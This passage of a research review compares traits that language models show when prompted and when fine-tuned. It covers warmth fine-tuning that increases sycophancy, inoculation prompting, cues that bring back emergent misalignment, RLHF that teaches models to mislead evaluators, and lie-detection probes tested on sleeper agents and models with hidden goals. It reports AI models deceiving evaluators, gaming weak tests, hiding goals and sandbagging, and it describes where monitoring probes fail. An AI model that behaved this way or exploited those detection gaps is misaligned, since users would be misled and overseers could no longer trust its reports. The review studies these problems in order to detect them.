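|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new prompt is enough | no | yes | no | yes |
| The new training is enough | no | no | yes | yes |
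| Both are needed | no | no | no | yes |

In the post's tests, the new models had no prompt, which is closest to the third column. They produced no teasers, which counts against training being enough by itself but fits both of the other explanations. No test restored the suspected prompt, so the post doesn't show that the prompt would produce teasers in any model. A prompt change still seems the most likely trigger, although training may have made the models ready to respond to it.

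The GPT-4o episode is a partial test of whether the system prompt's line about the user's vibe was enough to cause the flattery. If observers were right about the line's age, it had been used with earlier models before the worst flattery began. This is evidence that the line alone was not enough, though it could still have worsened a newly trained tendency to please people.

Outsiders can usually do only part of the test, because developers control access to old versions and do not always publish their prompts. They can still test the current model with a leaked prompt and with a neutral prompt of the same length. For a question that often draws teasers, a few dozen runs with each prompt would be enough. If the teasers returned with the leaked prompt but not with the neutral one, the evidence that the leaked prompt caused them would be much stronger.

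Even if the full test traced a behaviour to training, it wouldn't show that user feedback was responsible, because a developer's training combines many rewards and examples. Showing that would require comparing the model with a second one that went through the same training with the weight on user feedback set to zero. Meta made that comparison for hearts, but OpenAI's two posts on GPT-4o don't report one for thumbs-up ratings.

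## The same trait produced by a prompt and by fine-tuning

When a company changes a chatbot's system prompt and its weights in the same week, outsiders struggle to separate the two effects. Researchers who control a model can produce the same trait by prompting one version and fine-tuning another, then run the same tests on both. One such comparison concerns warmth. User feedback may well reward this trait, because Meta's chatbot became more cheerful when Meta trained it on hearts from users.

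### Five models learn to sound like a close friend

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer than the originals.

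Both versions of each model answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions made more errors on all four, with average increases of 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. Adjusted for task and model, the overall average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average for any of the four tasks.

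The team also extended the questions with sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude to the chatbot or a mistaken belief about the answer.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

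The warm models therefore did worst with people who were upset or wrong, although nobody had rewarded them for treating sad people differently. But the rewriting instructions asked for empathy with the person's emotions, so the models may have learned to respond more warmly to sad people and made more errors as a result. An evaluator who finds that a chatbot treats vulnerable users worse can't conclude from this alone that a reward taught it to target them. This difference in treatment was also much milder than the targeting Williams and colleagues found.

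### The cold control and the warmth prompt

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of what the training examples contain. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

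Other checks also suggested that warmth was the cause. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They scored about the same on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the extra errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

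The control does not establish exactly what the models learned from the "warm" examples. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reproduces the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o. The warm instructions were to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, and the cold instructions were to remove such validation. Validating someone's feelings is close to agreeing with them, so the models may have learned some of their sycophancy directly from the examples rather than as a side effect of a friendly tone.

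The team then gave a warmth prompt to the original versions of the same three models (only Qwen and Llama in the preprint). The prompt instructed the model to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and repeated most of the rewriting instructions. Accuracy fell again, but by less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when the user stated a mistaken belief.

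So a tester who had only prompted these models would have found that warmth can reduce accuracy, and that it does so most when users are wrong. But the tester would have underestimated the effect of fine-tuning, and might have missed it on some tasks.

Prompting may not be inherently weaker than fine-tuning. The article's main text gives no warmth scores for the prompted models, so they may have been less warm than the fine-tuned ones. The prompt in the preprint also ended with a reminder to change only the communication style. That reminder might have protected accuracy, and the fine-tuned models answered without it. A fairer comparison would adjust the prompt until the prompted and fine-tuned models sounded equally warm before counting errors.

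### Imitation and feedback

The warm models learned by imitating written examples, without user ratings of their responses. Their errors were a side effect of learning the warm style. In the study's regression, warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5, a modest increase compared with what training can produce when the errors themselves are rewarded.

Training on user feedback could add such a reward if, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, people who hold a mistaken belief prefer replies that confirm it. Other users might punish errors they notice, which would have the opposite effect. The warmth study can't show which effect would be larger.

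Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations for the trade-off. People often soften the truth to stay on good terms, and models learn from text in which they do so. Human raters may also have preferred warm answers to correct ones when developers trained the original models. In both cases, the model already linked warmth with agreement before the researchers fine-tuned it, which would explain why a prompt could also bring out that link.

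This suggests a better use for prompted tests than asking a model to manipulate. A tester who knows what users reward can instruct the original model to show that trait and see what else changes. If a company finds that its users like warmth, it can use a warmth prompt to get an early warning about errors and sycophancy with little effort.

### Putting the bad instruction inside the training

Another line of research uses prompts to control what fine-tuning teaches. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at about the same time, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Training examples that teach a useful skill often show a bad habit too. The developer therefore adds an instruction to the examples that requests the bad habit, fine-tunes the model on them, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.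 The model then tends to learn the skill without adopting the habit as its default.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish, written in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to use both Spanish and capitals. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English, but often still in capitals.

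Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In a simplified case with only two possible replies, training pushes the model towards the reply in the example with a force proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that reply. Suppose the example reply is in Spanish, and the model would give it 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it. Then 1 − P is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so the instruction makes the push about 20 times weaker.

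In one experiment, Tan and colleagues changed what an instruction meant to a model without changing its wording. They first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on replies in capitalized Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob", which had not worked before the model learned about Bob, now inoculated it against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. So the expectations a prompt creates in a model affect what it learns from later training.

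### Stronger prompts usually inoculate better

If this explanation is right, the instructions that bring out a trait most strongly before training should also best prevent the model from learning it. Wichers and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the unwanted trait each candidate instruction produced in the untrained model, and then how well it worked as an inoculation.

| Unwanted trait | Correlation between the two |
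|---|---|
| Scoring restaurant reviews by whether they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Harassment in replies to Reddit posts | 0.69 |
| Confirming a user's wrong maths answer | 0.57 |
| Code that passes the visible test and fails others | 0.57 |

These correlations suggest that prompting and fine-tuning have something in common, since a model that already shows the behaviour when prompted has less to learn from fine-tuning. But the data include neutral and unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", which neither bring out the trait nor prevent the model from learning it. Including them can produce a sizeable correlation even if, among the instructions that do both, those that bring out the trait more strongly are little better at preventing the model from learning it.

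The sycophancy case is the closest to manipulation and also one of the weakest. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposed a correct solution to a maths problem and the model praised and confirmed it. The model then began to confirm wrong solutions. Every instruction that failed to raise sycophancy before training also failed as an inoculation, so the test could rule out the poorest candidates. But three instructions that greatly raised sycophancy were also poor inoculations. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was a much better inoculation than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

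Instructions to praise the user mostly failed to reduce false agreement, but they did reduce praise in the trained model's replies. The instructions therefore affected praise and agreement differently, even though the two always appeared together in the training examples. A prompted test that measures praise may be a poor predictor of whether a model will learn to confirm mistakes.

The correlations could also have a simpler explanation that doesn't require prompts and fine-tuning to share an internal mechanism. If a reply is already likely, fine-tuning on it changes the model little, whatever made the reply likely. Inoculation would then show that the prompt and the training examples make the same replies more likely, possibly through quite different mechanisms.

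The correlations compare instructions within one model, so they can't show whether the models that respond most strongly to an instruction are also the ones that training changes most.

Both teams also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy replies written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, the instruction would also change which replies the model tries, and so which ones can earn a reward. The method can still work there. Anthropic has used it in reinforcement learning for a production model, and MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that it cut by 75–90% the broader misbehaviour that followed from cheating on tasks.

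An operator could also inoculate a model by accident. Suppose a company writes a system prompt telling its companion chatbot to keep people talking, then trains the chatbot on ratings from those conversations. The prompt would make clinginess less surprising during training, so the model might learn to be clingy mainly when that prompt, or something like it, is present. Someone who tested the model without the prompt would then see less of what it had learned. This extrapolates from experiments on copied examples, but it is another reason to test a chatbot with the prompt it had during training.

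### Traits that prompts barely bring out

Inoculation prompting depends on finding an instruction that elicits the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) built three setups around traits that instructions barely elicit. In the first, a model learns to write French in a cipher that it can't produce on request. In the second, a safety-trained model learns to produce hate speech, which it refuses to write when instructed. In the third, a base model learns sycophancy. Base models have learned to continue text but don't reliably follow instructions.

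Their alternative replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. They first train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait. They then attach it, keep its weights fixed, and train a second adapter on examples that contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Like the instruction, the first adapter makes the unwanted trait likely during this training. Afterward they discard it and keep the second adapter.

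In all three hard setups, the adapters were among the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest. Across the study's nine setups, the margin of error was too wide to show how much better adapters are in general. The three hard setups still support the idea that inoculation works only if the trait appears during training, and they show that an instruction can't always make it appear.

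The model in the hate-speech setup would have refused if told to produce hate speech, but fine-tuning on examples taught it to do so. GPT-5 similarly kept to humane principles when told to disregard them in HumaneBench, a prompted benchmark. The hate-speech result is a reason not to assume that GPT-5 would also resist being trained to disregard them.

The fine-tuning examples contained the hate speech, though, so the model never had to produce any itself. Under reinforcement learning, its refusals could have slowed learning by making harmful replies rare. But the flattery and omissions that users might reward are much less likely than hate speech to trigger a refusal.

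The cipher is weaker evidence about manipulation because it was a difficult new skill for the model. Even after 50,000 examples, the model's decoded French scored only a little above 0.20 for quality.

Wichers and colleagues also trained a base model, Qwen 2 7B, on code that cheats on tests. None of their instructions made the model cheat before training, but adding any of them to the training examples reduced cheating afterwards, compared with leaving the examples unchanged. The model may have learned to follow instructions during this training, so that the instructions began to work only once it was under way. Testing the instructions only before training would have missed this effect.

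### Prompts that work only after training

Training can also create links between behaviours that a prompt then brings out. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) invents three characters, each with two behaviours. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Quanquer is an alien who loves quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Acaciawl likes owls and acacia trees.

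They fine-tuned models on 1,000 documents about a character, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles, mixed with ordinary web text. This had almost no visible effect. When asked about friendship, for example, the model never discouraged it. They then wrote system prompts that requested one of the character's two behaviours and didn't mention the other.

| Character | Behaviour in the prompt | Linked behaviour | Original model | After the documents |
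|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 0% | 56% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 0% | 47% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 0% | 45% |

The percentages are the share of responses that showed the linked behaviour. Before training, the prompt therefore showed that the model had no tendency to connect rubber ducks with loneliness, but after training the same prompt revealed a connection that was not visible in the model's normal replies.

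Hahm and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples of the first behaviour instead of prompting for it. The linked behaviour then appeared in 49% to 93% of Qwen3.5-9B's responses. As in the warmth study, prompting and fine-tuning had the same kind of side effect, which was larger with fine-tuning in at least some cases. Once two behaviours are linked, prompting for one seems to be a fair way to find out what side effects further training might have.

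But the tester has to request the right behaviour. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on a similar behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the linked behaviour appeared in at most 10% of responses. Links could also form a chain. Some models were first trained on documents that paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and others that paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. After fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses, although no document mentioned the two together.

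These links were artificially strong because the instructions for writing the documents made the paired behaviours a defining mark of the character, and real text rarely emphasises a connection that much. The evaluation also used only ten questions for each behaviour, repeated ten times. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links form when companies train on much larger and messier collections of text. However, they regard the downside of warmth as a real example, and it did not depend on an invented character.

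Prompting a model before training can only reveal links between behaviors that are already present in the model. Training on user feedback could create new links. For instance, if dependent users reward both affection and approval of bad decisions, the model could learn to produce them together. Finding out what training changed therefore requires testing the model afterwards as well.

### Cues that bring a hidden trait back

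Probing a trained model works only if the prompt contains something the model has learned to respond to. Tan and colleagues found that they could fairly easily bring back traits they had suppressed by inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem through emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure computer code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

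GPT-4o fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to standard questions unrelated to code less than 0.4% of the time, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. With a system prompt that asked only for answers formatted as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for a mixture that was just 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, it rose to 31.2%.

The prompt contained no request for bad behaviour, but its resemblance to the training examples was enough to elicit it. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones contained fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

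Further training on good examples did not reliably remove the misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless replies could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained code-related cues. Williams and colleagues had seen something similar when they mixed safety data into training on user ratings.

These results suggest testing for learned manipulation with prompts that resemble the conversations in which users gave their feedback, including the product's usual system prompt and the way a user might describe a bad day. They also suggest that an instruction to behave well is not a neutral test, since Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in models that had learned to write insecure code under inoculation.

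The effect may be weaker after reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models generally responded less to such cues when they had trained on their own replies, as models do in reinforcement learning, though the misalignment did not disappear. They tested this only with supervised fine-tuning, on one dataset of obvious lies.

### Looking for cues inside the model

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would bring back a suppressed trait. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. Other prompts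 produced rates in between.

A model's hidden state is the set of numbers it computes at one of its layers while processing a text. Kwon and colleagues recorded this state just before the model began its answer and measured its similarity to the average state during training. Prompts with greater similarity tended to bring out more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity between the wording of the test prompt and the inoculation prompt predicted misalignment less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

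The gap was wider for a harmless trait, writing in capital letters. Hidden states gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity of wording gave slightly negative ones. Someone choosing test prompts by reading them could therefore miss the effective ones, because prompts that seem similar to a reader may produce different hidden states.

This small workshop study covers one family of models, two traits and a set of prompts the team hand-picked. The team also chose the layer with the highest correlation. The correlations do not establish that similar hidden states cause the trait to return. The method requires access to the model's weights and training examples, which outside testers of commercial chatbots lack.

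In principle, a developer could average the hidden states from conversations that users rated highly and search for test prompts that produce similar hidden states. Kwon and colleagues did not study a model trained on feedback, so it is unknown whether this would find learned manipulation. The developer would also have to separate the few conversations in which users rewarded harm from the many in which they rewarded good advice. Otherwise, the average would mostly reflect the good advice.

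### How close these studies come to a matched comparison

Researchers could directly test whether prompted manipulation predicts learned manipulation by instructing one copy of a model to win approval or keep users engaged, training another copy on user feedback, and scoring both on the same conversations. Several studies use part of this design.

| Study | Instruction | Training or selection | What it favoured |
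|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Be warm | Fine-tuning | Copying warm replies |
| Hahm and colleagues | Show one of two linked behaviours | Fine-tuning | Copying examples of that behaviour |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuade, by various means | Best-of-N selection | Predicted change in a person's opinion |
| Wei and colleagues | Persuade, with one technique allowed | Reinforcement learning | A simulated juror's belief in guilt |
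| Williams and colleagues | No instruction to win approval | Reinforcement learning | Simulated users' ratings |

None of the five papers studies both prompted manipulation and manipulation learned from user feedback. Wei and colleagues come close, but they rewarded the model for persuading jurors, who may not have enjoyed the conversation even when they changed their minds.

A matched study would also have to decide how strong a prompt to compare with how much training. If the prompted model flatters people mildly and the trained one has been through many rounds of feedback, a difference in harm might only reflect a weak prompt being compared with extensive training. One solution is to choose a prompt and a training checkpoint whose replies get the same average user rating, then compare which harmful replies each version gives and to whom.

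## Whether detectors built on instructed deception catch learned deception

A company that suspects its chatbot has learned to mislead users could look for signs inside the model as well as in its replies. Researchers have mostly built detectors using lies they instructed models to tell, because those examples are the easiest to collect. The company would need those detectors to also work on lies a model learned because they were rewarded.

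Many of these detectors are probes, which read a model's activations, the numbers that make up its hidden states. A researcher records them while the model gives honest answers and while it gives deceptive ones, then fits a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and fitting the probe sets the w's and b. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

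### Training on approval made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used ordinary training methods and never instructed a model to mislead anyone. One small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

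For the reading task, the team trained one version on a reward model of earlier evaluators' judgments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. Arena voters judge replies to their own questions, so training on their votes is fairly close to training on user feedback. For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

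Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluators | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
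| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the first reward and by 18.3 on the programming task. The trained reading model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flaws in the reward were probably responsible.

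### A probe that worked on a sleeper agent failed here

Wen and colleagues then tried a probing method that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The original probe was built from two examples, in which an assistant answered yes or no when asked whether it was a helpful AI. It detected the flawed programs with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.993.

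The team replaced the simple probe with a small neural network, tried many settings, and reported the best result for each model. It still did little better than chance on the models trained on human approval. Their explanation is that naturally emerging deception can be inherently different from deception that researchers induce, so a detector that works on one may not work on the other.

The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation for the probe's failure. A small model may write a wrong program because it doesn't know the right one, in which case it isn't lying and its activations would contain no sign of a lie. The sleeper agent, by contrast, changed its behaviour on a cue, which could leave a clear trace in its activations. Either way, the probe fails for a company hoping to catch misleading answers, but the result is weaker evidence about learned lies because nobody established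 that the models knew their answers were wrong.

### Instructed and trained lies with the same detectors

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, addressed this problem by checking what the models appeared to believe. They defined a lie as a statement the model believes is false. To elicit instructed lies, they selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then gave the model one of 64 system prompts that encouraged lying.

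To produce trained lies, the researchers fine-tuned 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it. For example, one kind of model assumed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether that belief affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

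The study compared three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The Apollo probe is trained on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations when it answers yes or no to whether it has just lied. The third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, checking the answer probabilities for unusual patterns. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

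| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe tended to score trained lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than chance. This was partly because the team had set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe caught only about one lie in 20.

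The trained lies were also about different things, so the drop doesn't show that training made lies harder to detect. To separate the two explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the system prompts behind the gender secrets. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on these instructed lies too, so their failure may have been due more to the kind of lie than to training. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained lies. This check covered only one of the three families of hidden behaviour.

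An LLM judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed. The judge might do much worse on a model like the therapy chatbot trained on simulated ratings, which almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

These models may also be too easy a test of whether detectors catch learned deception. Cooney and colleagues generated the training examples by giving a model a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour, then fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. They acknowledge that the trained models probably still resemble prompted ones. A model that learned to lie through reward might differ more from prompted models.

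### Larger probes transferred to most of the trained liars

Four months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results on seven of these fine-tuned models. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. Half of these contained a statement that the model should know was false, either from the conversation or from common knowledge. The lies came from many sources, including direct instructions, pressure and deception games. The probes also read several layers and, in the larger designs, many words at once.

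In the main test, the researchers asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal. The models denied it whether or not they had the goal, and a reader who saw only the denials couldn't tell the lies from the honest answers. The test covered eight models, one of which the researchers trained themselves. The detection AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at maths questions in English.

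This is good evidence that detectors can transfer from staged lies to trained ones. It doesn't show which change made the difference, because the team used more data, larger probes and a different scoring method. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, in which they asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. This did about as well as their largest type of probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908.

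The maths model's score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal when asked without an example. This matters for learned manipulation because the simulated therapy chatbot condemned recommending drugs when asked about it in general terms. A tester would probably do better to apply a probe just after a suspicious reply than to ask the model about its habits.

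The eighth model had learned to recommend a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt identified the user as a business customer. In those conversations, the probe caught 94% of its false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model denied the same goal and the probe flagged 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that in this context the model doesn't believe it has the goal. A chatbot that manipulates only dependent users could pass a similar test if the test included no conversations with such users.

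The team also tested the probes on false answers that models developed in China gave about politically sensitive topics. These answers came from the developers' training, and no researcher asked the models to lie. For all but the smallest model, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. But a judge had first removed answers that were neither clearly false nor clearly true, which made the task easier.

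Other evidence of successful transfer is less direct. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some models answer dangerous requests with convincing but deliberately useless instructions. Probes built from honest and dishonest prompts reliably identified these answers, although much of the testing used models that the researchers had told to deceive.

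### A probe may learn to recognize the instruction

The usual way of building a probe can explain some of the failures. A researcher gives the model the same unfinished statement after two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. Since the statement doesn't change, the probe can learn only the effect of the instruction.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. With the standard pair of instructions, the AUROC was 0.984 for a game in which the model had been explicitly told to lie, but 0.374 for known facts that the model misreported under pressure. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC for the misreported facts to 0.697.

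So transfer can fail even between two kinds of prompted lie. Probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, so the activations usually contained the information needed to detect the lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that some probes detect whether the model is working under a deceptive prompt, not whether it has successfully deceived anyone. A model that learned from user ratings to mislead users has no such prompt for the probe to detect.

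Detectors that read text could have a related problem. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* compared lies that 18 models told when they had only an incentive to lie with lies they told on instruction. The uninstructed lies used fewer kinds of deception, so a detector built on instructed lies would learn from many tactics that are uncommon in uninstructed ones.

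### Rewarded and instructed deception in the same game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) compared instructed and learned deception more directly. A model was given a secret number, either 0 or 1, and had to report it correctly to an ally but give the opposite to a rival. Some models learned this from a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, with penalties for the reverse. Others were instructed to deceive rivals.

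Jayabahu fitted probes to read the true number, using conversations with allies only for one set and conversations with both allies and rivals for another. He tested both sets on conversations with rivals.

| Model | Source of deception | AUROC, fitted on allies | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | Reward | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 9B | Instruction | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B | Reward | 0.023 | 1.000 |
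| Qwen 14B | Instruction | 0.019 | 1.000 |

Probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals show that the model still represented the truth when it lied. With an ally, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on allies could have learned either. With a rival, they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the expected answer gets the truth wrong nearly every time, which would explain a score near 0.

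In this game, whether the deception came from a reward or an instruction made almost no difference. An apparent difference between the two did not replicate when Jayabahu compared models from other families that deceived at similar rates. This counts against the idea that reward always produces a different kind of deception inside the model than instruction does.

However, the game is very simple. The prompt states the secret number, so the probe may only have been detecting a copy of it. No model deceived reliably when it had to work the number out. The successful probes also had about twice as many examples, including rival conversations labelled with the truth, and a company looking for unknown manipulation wouldn't have those labels.

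### Manipulation without a lie

Even a perfect lie detector would miss manipulation that contains no false claim, such as some appeals to guilt. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to find false statements and explicitly excluded true but misleading ones.

Some false replies may not be lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognize them. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. Detection of one form of sycophancy transferred fairly well to other forms, which is encouraging for detecting manipulation learned from user feedback. But the researchers suspect that the detector learned to recognize agreement, in which case it might also flag a chatbot that agrees with a user who is right.

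They offer three explanations for the failures. A model may be unable to inspect what caused its answer, so it invents a plausible reason without hiding anything. It may agree with a user by reflex, with no plan to mislead. Or the context may change what it believes, as when it adopts a role. Any of these could apply to a chatbot trained on user approval. If a model has learned to reassure people who want reassurance, it may never represent the reassurance as false, whereas an instructed deceiver has at least been told to deceive.

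Asking the model to check its own statements requires no probe and works moderately well. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, 2025) tested this at Anthropic on Claude models in five settings, two based on pressure in the prompt and three on fine-tuning. The average AUROC was 0.82, and it rose to 0.88 when they first trained the models to be honest on unrelated examples. Probes did poorly in early tests, and the team stopped developing them.

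Scores were much lower for a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which is the closest of the five to a chatbot that has learned to please its users. It put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models rated recipes with chocolate more highly. After the honesty training, it sometimes listed such habits when asked about its biases, but its training had included documents describing those biases, which it could draw on. A chatbot trained only on thumbs-up ratings would not have seen a description of what it had learned.
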